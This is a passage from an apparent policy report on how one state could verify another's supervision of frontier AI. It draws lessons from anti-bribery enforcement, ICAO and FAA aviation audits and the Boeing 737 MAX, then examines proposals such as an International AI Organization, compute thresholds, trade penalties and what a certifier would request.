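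The campaign group Transparency International scores each country on the investigations it opened, the charges it filed and the cases it concluded with sanctions over four years, giving more weight to later stages and major cases. To account for differences in size, it also considers each country's share of world exports, so a country with 5 per cent of exports has to do more than one with 0.5 per cent to reach the same category.

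Transparency International's *Exporting Corruption 2022* covered 47 large exporters and rated only the United States and Switzerland as active enforcers. Together they had 11.8 per cent of world exports. The group said foreign bribery went unpunished in 38 of the countries, which had 55 per cent of world exports. The ranking is old, but it shows how much the system depended on the United States before the pause.

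Exports are only a rough guide to how much bribery a country should be prosecuting, because arms and construction companies that sell to governments have more opportunities to bribe officials than farmers who sell to foreign supermarkets do. An AI treaty body could compare enforcement with each country's share of advanced computing power, which would be a closer measure of the activity the treaty restricts.

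### Whether pressure works only on medium-sized countries

The British and American cases suggest that peer pressure can sway a medium-sized country but not the strongest one. The United States resumed enforcement in the month it was due to report back to the Working Group, but the President's order had already set a timetable that would explain this, and the new guidelines kept much of what the other parties objected to. The Working Group's strongest warning would also put little pressure on the United States, because few businesses can avoid dealing with American companies.

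Medium-sized countries have a weaker record than the theory implies. Spain had fully carried out 15 of the 70 recommendations it received in 2022, partly carried out 21, and failed to address 34, according to the National Law Review's *Spain's Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025). Even Switzerland, one of the two active enforcers, received a high-level mission in June 2025 over low fines and poor protection for whistleblowers. Lithuania did better, leaving only eight of 49 recommendations undone, though that count comes from its own anti-corruption agency, the Special Investigation Service, in *OECD Acknowledges Lithuania's Significant Progress in Implementing Foreign Bribery Recommendations* (2025).

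So size explains only part of the difference. What a government wants from other governments may matter more. Goudriaan noted that countries preparing to join the European Union are strengthening their anti-corruption systems, and a country that is already a member has less to gain. The United States is also only one case, and because it led enforcement for most of the Convention's history, its peers had little reason to press it hard until 2025.

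### When another country can prosecute

If a state won't prosecute its own company, another party sometimes can. American law covers foreign companies whose securities are registered in the United States, and the British act covers foreign companies that do some of their business in Britain. When more than one party has jurisdiction, Article 4 of the Convention requires them to consult, if one of them asks, about which should prosecute.

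BAE itself is an example. In 2010 it pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to defraud the American government, partly through false statements about its precautions against bribery, and paid a $400 million fine. The charges described benefits that BAE gave a Saudi official. BAE was not convicted of bribery, but American prosecutors went further on the Saudi contracts than Britain had been willing to go.

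Other countries may now be able to do the same to American companies. Britain, France and Switzerland announced a prosecutors' taskforce in March 2025. France, Estonia and Ukraine later settled a case jointly. In May 2026, Britain concluded its first deferred prosecution agreement for foreign bribery in five years. Such an agreement lets a company avoid conviction if it pays a penalty and meets other conditions. Drago Kos, a third former chair of the Working Group, sees these countries filling the gap. The evidence so far is thin. The taskforce has no shared jurisdiction, and foreign-bribery prosecutions failed in both Britain and Belgium early in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for February 2026* (2026).

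Joint cases are also rare. An OECD study found 31 cases in which countries co-ordinated their action against a company between December 2008 and March 2026, or fewer than two a year, according to anticor.world (2026). Bonucci and Daniel point out that the model developed around a single authority that could anchor a global settlement, and nobody knows how well it will work without one.

A foreign prosecutor often needs documents and witnesses from the company's home country, and the home government may be the one protecting the company. Bribery leaves evidence in other countries, such as a payment through a Swiss bank or an official who talks, but a training run in a company's own data centre might leave none. Other parties to an AI treaty could still act against a company that sells its models in their markets, as the EU can under its own law, but only if they learned about the breach. The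 treaty could require each party to hand over evidence about its own companies when another party opens a case. Its drafters would also have to decide whether a government may refuse on grounds of national security, since Article 5 of the anti-bribery convention left that open and Britain relied on that omission.

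## Aviation audits of national regulators and the Boeing 737 MAX

When a government ignores its companies' bribery, other countries can pressure that government to change, or they can prosecute the companies themselves. They have a simpler option with foreign airlines, because they can refuse to let them land. But no country can inspect every foreign airline that arrives, so each country relies on the airline's own government to license pilots, check maintenance and ground unsafe aircraft.

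The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency in Montreal, checks whether governments oversee aviation safety. Its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme, launched in 1999, examines national regulators rather than airlines. Several proposals for AI supervision are based on its design.

### 790 questions and one score

ICAO divides a regulator's work into eight "critical elements". ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, gives average scores for 159 states:

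| Critical element | Kind of evidence | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | Law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Detailed regulations | Law | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. A regulator with defined tasks, staff and money | Capacity | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified technical staff | Capacity | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Guidance, tools and safety information | Capacity | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Activity | 69.4% | 74.0% |
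| 7. Surveillance of licence holders | Activity | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolution of safety problems | Activity | 55.1% | 57.1% |

None of the elements measures effect directly. The eighth, which has the lowest score, comes closest because ICAO expects a regulator to track whether companies fix the problems it finds. Over the ten years, the first five elements gained 9.6 points on average and the last three only 3.7. Practice also lagged behind rules in the money-laundering reviews.

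To produce these scores, auditors work through standard "protocol questions". The edition they used in this period had 790, each tied to one critical element and one subject, such as pilot licensing or accident investigation. The auditors mark each question satisfactory or not satisfactory, and ICAO calculates what it calls effective implementation:

effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

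If 700 questions apply to a state and the auditors mark 560 satisfactory, the state scores 80 per cent. Questions about building aircraft do not apply to a country that builds none. Every applicable question counts equally in the overall score, so an out-of-date procedure can lower it as much as a failure to act against a dangerous airline. ICAO also calculates one score for the last three elements and another for "priority" questions, which have the most bearing on safety in flight. B would learn more about A from those two scores than from the overall score.

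### How a finding opens and closes

ICAO raises a finding when it can't get enough evidence that a state complies with the standard behind a question. The state therefore has to prove that it complies, as in a money-laundering review. For example, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026), ICAO's 2025 audit led it to ask New Zealand to find more resources, train staff more systematically, and make sure that its inspectors cover every significant part of the industry at set intervals.

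To close a finding, the state has to correct every deficiency in it and submit evidence. ICAO can check a new law or written procedure from Montreal, but it generally has to send a team to verify that inspections are taking place. If the evidence is good enough, ICAO marks the question satisfactory and the state's score rises. New Zealand has a multi-year plan to address its findings and can ask ICAO for a follow-up check.

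New Zealand scored 70.05 per cent, lower than in its previous audit. The authority said that ICAO attributed the result to a more systematic method and did not think it indicated unsafe conditions. That explanation is plausible, even though it suits the regulator, because scores change a great deal between audits. In repeat audits over the past decade, 50 scores rose, by an average of about 21 points, and 39 fell, by an average of about 15. Some regulators will have improved or declined that much, but changes in method and differences between auditors probably explain part of the movement. B therefore shouldn't read much into a gap of a few points between two states.

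Since 2013 ICAO has called its method "continuous monitoring". States file information through an online system, and ICAO decides which states to visit partly based on risk. Full audits can still be many years apart. New Zealand's previous one was in 2006, and the United States waited 17 years between audits. Funding may be part of the reason. ICAO's *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process* found that the programme depended on unstable funding and relied heavily on consultants and staff on loan.

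ICAO declares a Significant Safety Concern for the most serious failures. According to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, this means the state's oversight is too weak to ensure that its industry follows the standards, not necessarily that a particular airline is unsafe. ICAO shares the technical details with all its members so they can decide whether to act. In 2015, it declared a concern over how Thailand certified its airlines. Thailand had to recertify its international airlines, and ICAO closed the concern in 2017.

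Public sources give other states less detail about ordinary findings. By mid-2008 every member had agreed to publish either its full audit report or a one-page chart, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). ICAO now publishes the scores itself.

### The American rating of foreign regulators

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, has rated foreign regulators since 1992, before ICAO had an audit programme. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, a small team that includes inspectors and a lawyer visits the foreign regulator for about a week, using a checklist based on ICAO's eight elements. If the regulator seems to fall short, it can present its corrections before the FAA decides.

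A country that meets the standards on all eight elements is in Category 1, and one that fails on any of them is in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing services to the United States but can't add any. They also can't begin a codeshare, an arrangement in which an American airline sells seats on their flights under its own name.

The FAA downgraded Thailand to Category 2 in 2015, the same year ICAO raised its concern. Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025) attributes the downgrade to a shortage of technical officers and problems with certifying the transport of hazardous goods. Thai Airways had flown from Bangkok to New York and Los Angeles until late 2015, and the rating barred it from returning until the FAA restored Category 1 in April 2025.

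For more than seven of those years, B would have found that ICAO had closed its concern about Thailand while the FAA still rated the country as deficient. Both could have been right, because ICAO's concern was about one serious failure, whereas the FAA requires a country to meet the standards on every element.

Mexico regained its rating faster. The Express Tribune noted that the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021. The FAA restored the rating after the two regulators had worked together for a little more than two years. Mexico News Daily's *US restores Mexico's aviation safety rating to Category 1* reported that Mexican airlines could then add routes and American airlines could again sell tickets on their Mexican partners' flights. The downgrade had therefore cost American airlines money too.

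The public learns little about why a country fails an audit. When the FAA (2019) downgraded Malaysia, which had been in Category 1 since 2003, it said the regulator was deficient in "one or more areas", such as trained personnel or record-keeping. The Malaysian government received the details, but a third country would not have known which areas were deficient.

The rating puts pressure only on countries whose airlines want to fly to the United States or work with American partners, and the FAA does not rate itself.

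### Whether audit scores predict accidents

Early audits found serious gaps in oversight. The Flight Safety Foundation (2007) reported that 68 per cent of audited states had no formal programme for monitoring whether airlines followed the rules. It also described an ICAO analysis in which regions with weaker oversight had higher accident rates. This correlation is useful evidence, but it can't isolate the effect of oversight, because regions with weak regulators also tend to be poorer, and their airlines may fly older aircraft into worse airports. Because it compares regions, it also can't show whether a particular country's audit score predicts its accidents.

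In its own report, ICAO calculates how many fatal accidents today's traffic would produce at the lowest fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999. The actual number is far lower. But the comparison does not separate the effect of the audits from that of other improvements since 1999, including better aircraft, and ICAO acknowledges that technology and other safety measures contributed.

Fatal crashes are also too rare to test most regulators. Worldwide there was about one for every 2.5 to 3 million airliner flights in the years before 2019, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). At that rate, a country with 100,000 flights a year would have one fatal crash every 25 to 30 years. Even if its airlines crashed at three times the average rate, the country would be more likely than not to go five years without a fatal crash. An AI treaty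 body that tried to validate its audits against disasters would have the same difficulty, and a much shorter record to work with.

### The United States scores 91 per cent

ICAO audited the United States in 2007 and gave it a score of 91 per cent, against a global average of 56. Robert Sturgell, the FAA's acting head, said the audit "validates our systems approach to safety", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *U.S. Aviation System Shines in ICAO Audit* (2008).

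In March 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, a more fuel-efficient version of an airliner it had first certified in 1967. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta. Nine days later the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual but let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people.

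China grounded the aircraft on 11 March. The European Union and several other countries followed on 12 March, when the FAA said it saw no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded the aircraft on the morning of 13 March, and the FAA did so that afternoon, citing new evidence that linked the two crashes. Waiting for evidence is defensible, but other regulators had usually followed the FAA on American aircraft, and this time many of them decided not to wait for the FAA.

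ICAO's score for the United States fell slightly in 2020, from 91.1 to 90.9 per cent, probably because ICAO had revised its questions. The 2007 audit could not have examined the 737 MAX, which Boeing had not yet designed. But an official who looked up the American score on the day of the second crash would have seen a 12-year-old result that gave no sign of a problem.

### Boeing employees working for the regulator

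Under a programme that began in 2009, the FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to inspect and approve work on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays its employees in this role, but they are supposed to make their decisions for the FAA, free from pressure by the rest of the company.

Delegation is common around the world because it gives regulators access to experts they could not afford to hire. An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate, since most of the engineers who understand frontier models work for AI companies. ICAO accepts delegation, but its seventh critical element requires the regulator to supervise the people it authorises.

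The Joint Authorities Technical Review examined how this worked for the 737 MAX, focusing on software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. Boeing first designed it for certain high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser much further.

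The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals for the aircraft to Boeing. It objected to the FAA's weak supervision of the delegated work rather than to the amount delegated. The FAA office responsible for Boeing had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience with important technology on the aircraft. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate. The review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

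The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but information about it reached separate groups in fragments, and nobody put the pieces together. Boeing didn't consistently update its safety analysis as the design changed. MCAS was taken out of the draft manual for pilots, so the FAA board that decides how pilots should train did not fully understand the system. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) summarised the findings as Boeing withholding key information and the FAA lacking expertise. The FAA, which corresponds to A's regulator in the earlier example, was partly unable to supervise and partly misinformed. According to the review, fully informed FAA staff would probably have demanded further analysis, which would likely have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' other main control over the nose.

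Boeing's assumption about pilots' response times shows how a dangerous design could get through an apparently orderly process. FAA guidance for test pilots allowed one second to recognise a fault and three to react, and Boeing assumed that ordinary pilots would respond in the same four seconds. In that time, MCAS would move the stabiliser only 1.08 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second, which Boeing expected pilots to manage. But test pilots know which fault is coming. A NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer, and the reviewers could find no research to support the FAA's figures.

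An auditor could have confirmed that Boeing's assumption matched the guidance without noticing that the guidance was unsound. The review warned more broadly that complying with every rule does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe. Rules for frontier models would probably be even less complete, because AI changes faster than aircraft do.

### Why the United States let foreigners look

The review is a rare case of foreign officials examining how a leading state supervised its leading company. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the American accident investigation board, led 28 people from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The team met for four weeks in all, interviewed FAA and Boeing staff, and spent two weeks reviewing certification documents and data held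 by Boeing. It would be remarkable today for a team that included Chinese officials to spend two weeks reviewing the internal safety records of an American AI company.

The FAA said it set up the review because the crashes seemed to have similar causes. It probably also had to involve other countries, because Boeing sells airliners worldwide and each country decides which aircraft may use its airspace. The FAA could lift its own grounding order but could not make China or the European Union lift theirs, and they would have been hard to persuade with a purely American inquiry. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the findings a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy among regulators. Congress was also pressing the agency, and Hart presented the review to the Senate Commerce Committee (2019) on the first anniversary of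 the Lion Air crash.

The FAA said the review would not inform its decision on whether to return the aircraft to service, so the need for foreign approval can only be part of the explanation.

The terms of the review also made it easier to accept. The FAA wrote the charter, which covered only the flight control system. The team could recommend changes but not require them, and members did not have to agree on their recommendations. The findings were still harsh and public, perhaps because the foreign regulators had their own reputations to protect. B could accept similar limits on a review of A's AI regulator if B could choose some of the reviewers and publish their findings.

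A weakness of the 737 MAX precedent is that it came about only after two crashes. It also depended on foreign regulators' power to keep the aircraft out of their airspace. They would have no similar leverage over an AI company that trained a dangerous model and used it only at home. A treaty could avoid relying on that leverage by letting other parties call for a joint review after a serious incident.

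### The United States scores 89 per cent

The FAA took back some of the work it had delegated to Boeing. In November 2019 it began issuing the final airworthiness certificate for every 737 MAX itself, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. A 2020 law also tightened the rules on certification and on interference with the employees who act for the FAA. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue certificates for both models again, in alternate weeks.

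On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of the fuselage of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX over Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier. This time the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). B could count these actions as good evidence of willingness, because they hurt the country's largest aircraft maker. B could learn less from them about whether the FAA could have found the fault before the panel blew out.

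ICAO's auditors arrived that July. AVweb's *ICAO Launches Probe Of U.S. Aviation Safety Infrastructure* reported that there were 12 of them, from 10 countries. American officials had been preparing for 18 months. Their slides, *USOAP Audit of the United States*, which ICAO hosts, describe how they held mock audits, arranged for lawyers to approve evidence, and looked for weak points to fix before the auditors came. The auditors had nine working days on site to cover 790 questions about a system with more than 5,000 air operators and 1,400 approved manufacturers.

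FAA's *Safety* reports that the United States scored 89.08 per cent, with no Significant Safety Concern. If nearly all the audit questions applied, the United States failed about 85.

Three months later, the Office of Inspector General, which audits the US Department of Transportation, concluded instead in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving problems in Boeing's factories were "not effective". The FAA had completed more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when its own rules required only 54, a record that would have impressed B.

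However, inspectors largely chose what to examine, and some chose processes they already knew. They seldom arrived unannounced or worked outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, although Boeing did some tasks only at other times. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, and the FAA kept no full list of those it had checked, so it could not calculate how often Boeing broke the rules. The DOT Office of Inspector General also found that FAA managers had started a request to expand the work delegated to Boeing without knowing about ongoing investigations into undue pressure on Boeing staff.

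American accident investigators also found the FAA's supervision inadequate. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* blamed the accident mainly on Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its workers properly. It listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause, because the FAA had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with how it recorded the removal of parts.

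ICAO's score is consistent with these two verdicts because factory supervision was a small part of its audit, which also covered airports, air traffic control, pilot licensing and much else. If, hypothetically, 20 of the 790 questions were about aircraft factories, a regulator that failed all 20 would lose only about 2.5 points. ICAO's standard for surveillance also calls for documented processes and planned inspections, and the FAA had plenty of both. The FAA's weakness was in what its inspectors chose to look at, which 12 visitors could hardly have discovered in nine days. The inspector general's staff had far more time and looked at only one company.

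The most revealing evidence about the FAA came from other parts of the American government, which were free to criticise it in public and still do. In 2026 the Associated Press reported that the inspector general had found the FAA had too few staff to monitor United Airlines' maintenance effectively, and that inspectors had sometimes replaced visits with virtual inspections. This is a problem for B because a country without such watchdogs might get the same score from ICAO, and B would have no other evidence to check it against.

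Since 1 August 2026, ICAO's auditors have used new questions on how well states manage safety risks, with a separate score for the results, according to Luna (2026), in *Just Culture Voluntary Safety Reporting and the State Safety Programme*. Auditors will still mark each answer satisfactory or not satisfactory, but they are to base this on how a state's safety programme performs in practice.

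## Certifying a state's AI supervision

ICAO's auditors grade a country's aviation regulator, and that regulator supervises the airlines. No international body yet grades AI regulators. The closest thing to a binding international agreement on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, including Britain, separate from the European Union. The EU, the United States, Canada and Japan have also signed the Convention, but China took no part in negotiating it.

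A state must ratify the Convention, not just sign it, before it is obliged to carry it out. The Convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe.

### What a report under the Convention would leave out

Article 26 of the Convention requires each party to have at least one independent oversight body with enough powers, expertise and money. Under Article 24, each party must report to the others on how it has applied the Convention to public authorities and private companies, first within two years of joining and then periodically.

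If A joined, its report could name a regulator, quote a statute and give a budget. This would give B evidence that A has a law and some evidence that A can enforce it. But Article 24 does not require A to say how many companies the regulator inspected, what it refused to allow, or whether any company changed a model as a result. The parties could add such questions, since they jointly decide the reports' format. The other parties would still have to take most of A's answers on trust, because the Convention does not provide for inspectors.

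The Convention also covers little of what B worries about, so A could file a complete and honest report without mentioning any training runs. The Convention addresses AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It largely leaves out research on systems not yet available for use, and it does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect national security. For private companies, a party may choose "other appropriate measures" in place of the Convention's own obligations.

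### The International AI Organization

The fullest proposal for checking governments comes from Trager and colleagues, who want states to set up an International AI Organization (IAIO). The IAIO would certify a state's supervision of AI, rather than individual companies or models, if the state had adopted international standards in its law and could reliably enforce them.

A certificate based only on laws and capacity would be easy to get. FATF's reviews found that far more countries have the powers to supervise firms than can show results. Trager and colleagues seem aware of this, because they expect the IAIO to assess outcomes, as FATF does. However, they also cite the worldwide rise in FATF's technical grades, which mostly measure law, as a sign that the model works. They do not specify what evidence of outcomes the IAIO would collect.

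They are more specific about the rules that a state would have to enforce. They suggest three kinds of licence:

| Licence | Who would need it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developers of models trained with more than, for example, 10^24 operations | Tell the regulator in advance about the training method, data and hardware; have the risks evaluated; prevent copying and harmful modification |
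| Company | Firms that train models with more than a set amount of compute | Show that their systems are secure; follow guidance on sharing models; document past compliance |
| Data centre | Sites or operators with more than, for example, 1,000 data-centre chips | Account for all chips bought; refuse unlicensed customers; report customers who train frontier models |

These licences would produce records that a certifier could compare. If a company trained a large model without a licence in a rented data centre, the records would match only if the operator also broke the law by not reporting the training. The comparison is weaker when a company owns its data centres, because the same managers would be responsible for both sets of records.

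The IAIO might also track who owns AI chips and where they are, which would give it a chip count that did not come from A. Suppose chipmakers report selling 60,000 chips to buyers in A, and A's licensed data centres account for 45,000. A would have to explain the other 15,000. Some might be in small, unlicensed sites and others might have left the country, but A's regulator ought to know which.

### How the threshold aged

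Trager and colleagues offered 10^24 operations only as an example and said regulators would have to adjust the figure over time. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the largest training runs at about 10^26 operations, already a hundred times that figure. The EU's presumption of systemic risk starts at 10^25 operations.

The two example limits in the table were fairly consistent with each other in 2023. An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, so 1,000 of them would reach 10^24 operations in about 29 days but would need nearly eight years to reach 10^26. If states raised the limit for models to 10^26 and kept the limit for data centres unchanged, they would license many sites that could not carry out a frontier training run by themselves. A limit on a site's total computing speed, which Trager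 and colleagues mention as an alternative, would at least account for faster chips.

Raising the threshold is risky because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. If the compute needed fell to a third of its previous level each year (an invented rate), a model that took 10^24 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^22 in 2026. A high threshold may therefore eventually miss dangerous models trained with little compute. A low threshold makes regulators spend time on ordinary models, but a regulator that had to choose one number would probably do better to start low and exempt models that pass a quick test.

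The threshold is difficult for an international body to set because it depends on how efficient the best algorithms are, and companies keep those secret. The IAIO might be able to estimate efficiency without seeing any algorithm, by comparing each model's training compute with its test scores. Every state would then have to put the new threshold into its law, which could take years, as it has with the chemicals added to Schedule 1. A certifier should therefore ask whether A's regulator can change the threshold by order, without a new statute.

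### Trade limits as the penalty

A state without a certificate would lose trade. Certified states would refuse to import products that an uncertified state's AI had contributed to, and could also refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to that state.

Governments often fail to punish one another for breaking agreements, because each would rather let others bear the burden. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. If state A lost its certificate and state B kept trading with it, B would risk losing its own. Governments could then avoid punishing A only by acting together.

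This arrangement would be harder to launch, because each founding state would have to commit to future trade bans before knowing which country they would affect. Trager and colleagues warn that the agreement could also weaken or collapse if a key state left, because others might follow.

The import ban would be difficult to apply to most products. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer in A used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes, and before long AI may contribute to almost everything companies sell. AI services reach customers over the internet without passing through a port. A ban on the models and on renting computing power would be more realistic. Limits on chip exports are more practical still because few companies make the chips, although smugglers have already got around the American controls.

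### Leaving the inspections to home regulators

The IAIO would normally leave inspections to each state's own regulator, mainly to protect secrets. Anyone who examines a frontier developer closely enough to judge its safety may learn how its algorithms work, how it prepares its data and which training settings it uses. Foreign inspectors could take that knowledge home, and hackers could steal what the inspectors stored. Trager and colleagues describe the home regulator as a "firewall" between the company and the international body.

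The drawback of this design is that the IAIO relies on the regulator for its information about companies. If a company deceives A's regulator, the certifier will receive the same false information in a well-organised file. If A's regulator chooses not to look closely, its file will record fewer problems than a diligent regulator's would. Japan's trade ministry could have shown a visiting certifier an application for Toshiba Machine's milling machines and a decision on it, and both would have looked normal.

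As a partial remedy, the proposal says the IAIO could monitor companies directly if their government asked. The organisation would do the technical work, and the government would still impose any penalties. This would help a small country that can't afford its own specialists, and would make its claims more believable. Hans Blix, who once ran the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), compared his inspectors to people who check lifts, and remarked that passengers might not trust a notice saying the building's owner had done the inspection.

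If monitoring were optional, governments with the most to hide would presumably not ask for it. Certified states could make monitoring a condition of trade, but Trager and colleagues expect that to be controversial, and it might make the certificate less attractive. Even so, if A had a leading AI company and invited the IAIO in without being required to, B would have good evidence that A was willing to supervise that company.

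The certifier could also accept information from other governments. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA began to consider intelligence from its members. It limited access to this intelligence to a few staff, made them sign non-disclosure agreements, and kept the ability to check the information itself. If B's intelligence service learned of an undeclared data centre in A, it could tell the certifier privately, and the certifier could ask A for a full list of sites without revealing why.

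### Later proposals

Western and Chinese scientists met in Venice in September 2024 as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed a body through which national AI safety authorities would develop and audit safety regulations across countries. The body would start by ensuring that states adopted a minimum set of measures, including a register of models and "tripwires" (warning signs that trigger action). Later it could set standards for verifying that each state enforced its rules, and states could make access to their markets depend on compliance.

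The Venice plan resembles the IAIO, but relies less on the home regulator. Independent auditors would have access to a developer's staff, systems and records before release. For the most capable models, states could also require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case, a detailed argument that the system is safe, before the developer trains the model further. Technical methods that would let one state check another's claims about safety and large training runs did not exist in 2024, and the scientists asked for international teams to develop and stress-test them. If those methods worked, the certifier could compare their results with the regulator's files.

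*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, suggests that an international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models) should oversee audits of models, information security and company governance. The network could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Pausing development is a much stronger power than certification, and few governments would readily let foreign officials stop their leading company's training run.

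Political leaders have been more cautious than the researchers. In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when models cross agreed levels of capability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission among the statement's backers, and described the proposed body as one that would "verify compliance", which is stronger than the statement's own wording.

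An institution could enable verification by certifying governments, lending them experts or publishing a testing manual. This vagueness probably helped to attract signatures, and Komaitis (2026) reports in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that more than 30 countries had signed by mid-October. He doubts that a single global institution is right and would rather connect many centres of expertise, as the internet's technical bodies do. His reason is that few institutions can test a frontier model independently, so regulators may depend on companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. Certification would have the same problem, because the certifier would depend on those regulators.

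On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a further text, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promise compliance with safety standards under national authorities, with independent third-party evaluation. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would let B compare what different countries tested and found. But the declaration creates no body to check the national authorities. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

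Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic about checking the companies. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. If they are right, a certifier could ask for the auditors' findings as well as the regulator's, but it would still need to know what the regulator did when an auditor found a problem.

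### Who has not joined

The United States and China signed neither the September statement nor the Paris Declaration. Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the September statement when the Dutch government released it on the 22nd, though France joined soon afterwards. Britain and Japan then signed the Paris Declaration. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has said he wants to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

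Companies have sometimes made commitments that their governments have not. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed in Paris, although the United States did not. They promised, among other things, to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. B may welcome these promises, but they do not oblige the American government to supervise the companies.

A few states could start without the two largest AI powers. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could agree on minimum standards and use trade to draw in the rest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a similar idea, which is for democracies to co-ordinate regulation and keep advanced chips from their adversaries. Ryan (2026) argues against this in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, because verification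 requires access to the places where the risks are and states are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. Ryan wants a body with wider membership to have the power to certify the most dangerous systems.

Ryan is right that a club could not verify anything inside a country that refused to join, but a universal body might take too long to negotiate. Ryan recalls that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on verifying the ban on biological weapons, ending a decade of work. He concludes that states should begin designing AI verification early. A small group could do that by testing methods on its own members while wider negotiations continued.

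### What a certifier would ask for

A certifier's assessment would depend on what it could request from state A's regulator and on who chose the case files it reviewed. If A chose them, it would pick its best work. The certifier should therefore begin with a register of every licence application, including those that companies withdrew, and select the case files itself.

A good case file lets an outsider follow the regulator's decision. It contains the company's application, the regulator's questions, the test results, any disagreement among the staff, and the reasons for the decision. A file that holds only the company's documents and an approval suggests that nobody checked them. Suppose A's regulator decided 30 applications in a year and approved three of them without reading them properly. If the certifier read ten files at random, it would have a 72 per cent chance of drawing at least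 one of the three. There are few enough frontier developers that the certifier could probably read all 30 files.

Officials could improve a sparse file shortly before the certifier visits. To guard against this, the certifier could ask the company for its copies of the letters in the file and interview each official separately about what they remember.

The most useful files would concern releases that the regulator refused or delayed. For each one, the certifier would want the planned release date, the test the model failed, what the company changed, and the result of the repeat test. Angry letters from the company would also be useful evidence, since companies seldom complain about supervision that doesn't burden them. State A could stage a refusal with a minor model, but it would be expensive to fake a delay to its leading company's main product while rivals released theirs.

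A regulator that never refuses a licence may still be strict, because companies may fix problems before applying. The certifier could instead look for conditions the regulator attached to licences, or for early drafts showing that a company changed its plans after meeting officials. If it found neither over several years, the state would have little evidence that its supervision changed anything.

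To find out whether A's staff can run tests, the certifier could hide a dangerous flaw in a small model of its own and see whether they find it. This would reveal no company's secrets. One test would prove little, so suppose the certifier sets five and requires staff to pass at least four. Staff who find such flaws 90 per cent of the time would pass about 92 per cent of the time, and staff who find them half the time would pass 19 per cent of the time. Requiring all five would cut the weaker team's chance to 3 per cent, but the good team would then fail about four times in ten. The certifier should also choose the participants from A's payroll, or A might borrow a company's best engineers for the day.

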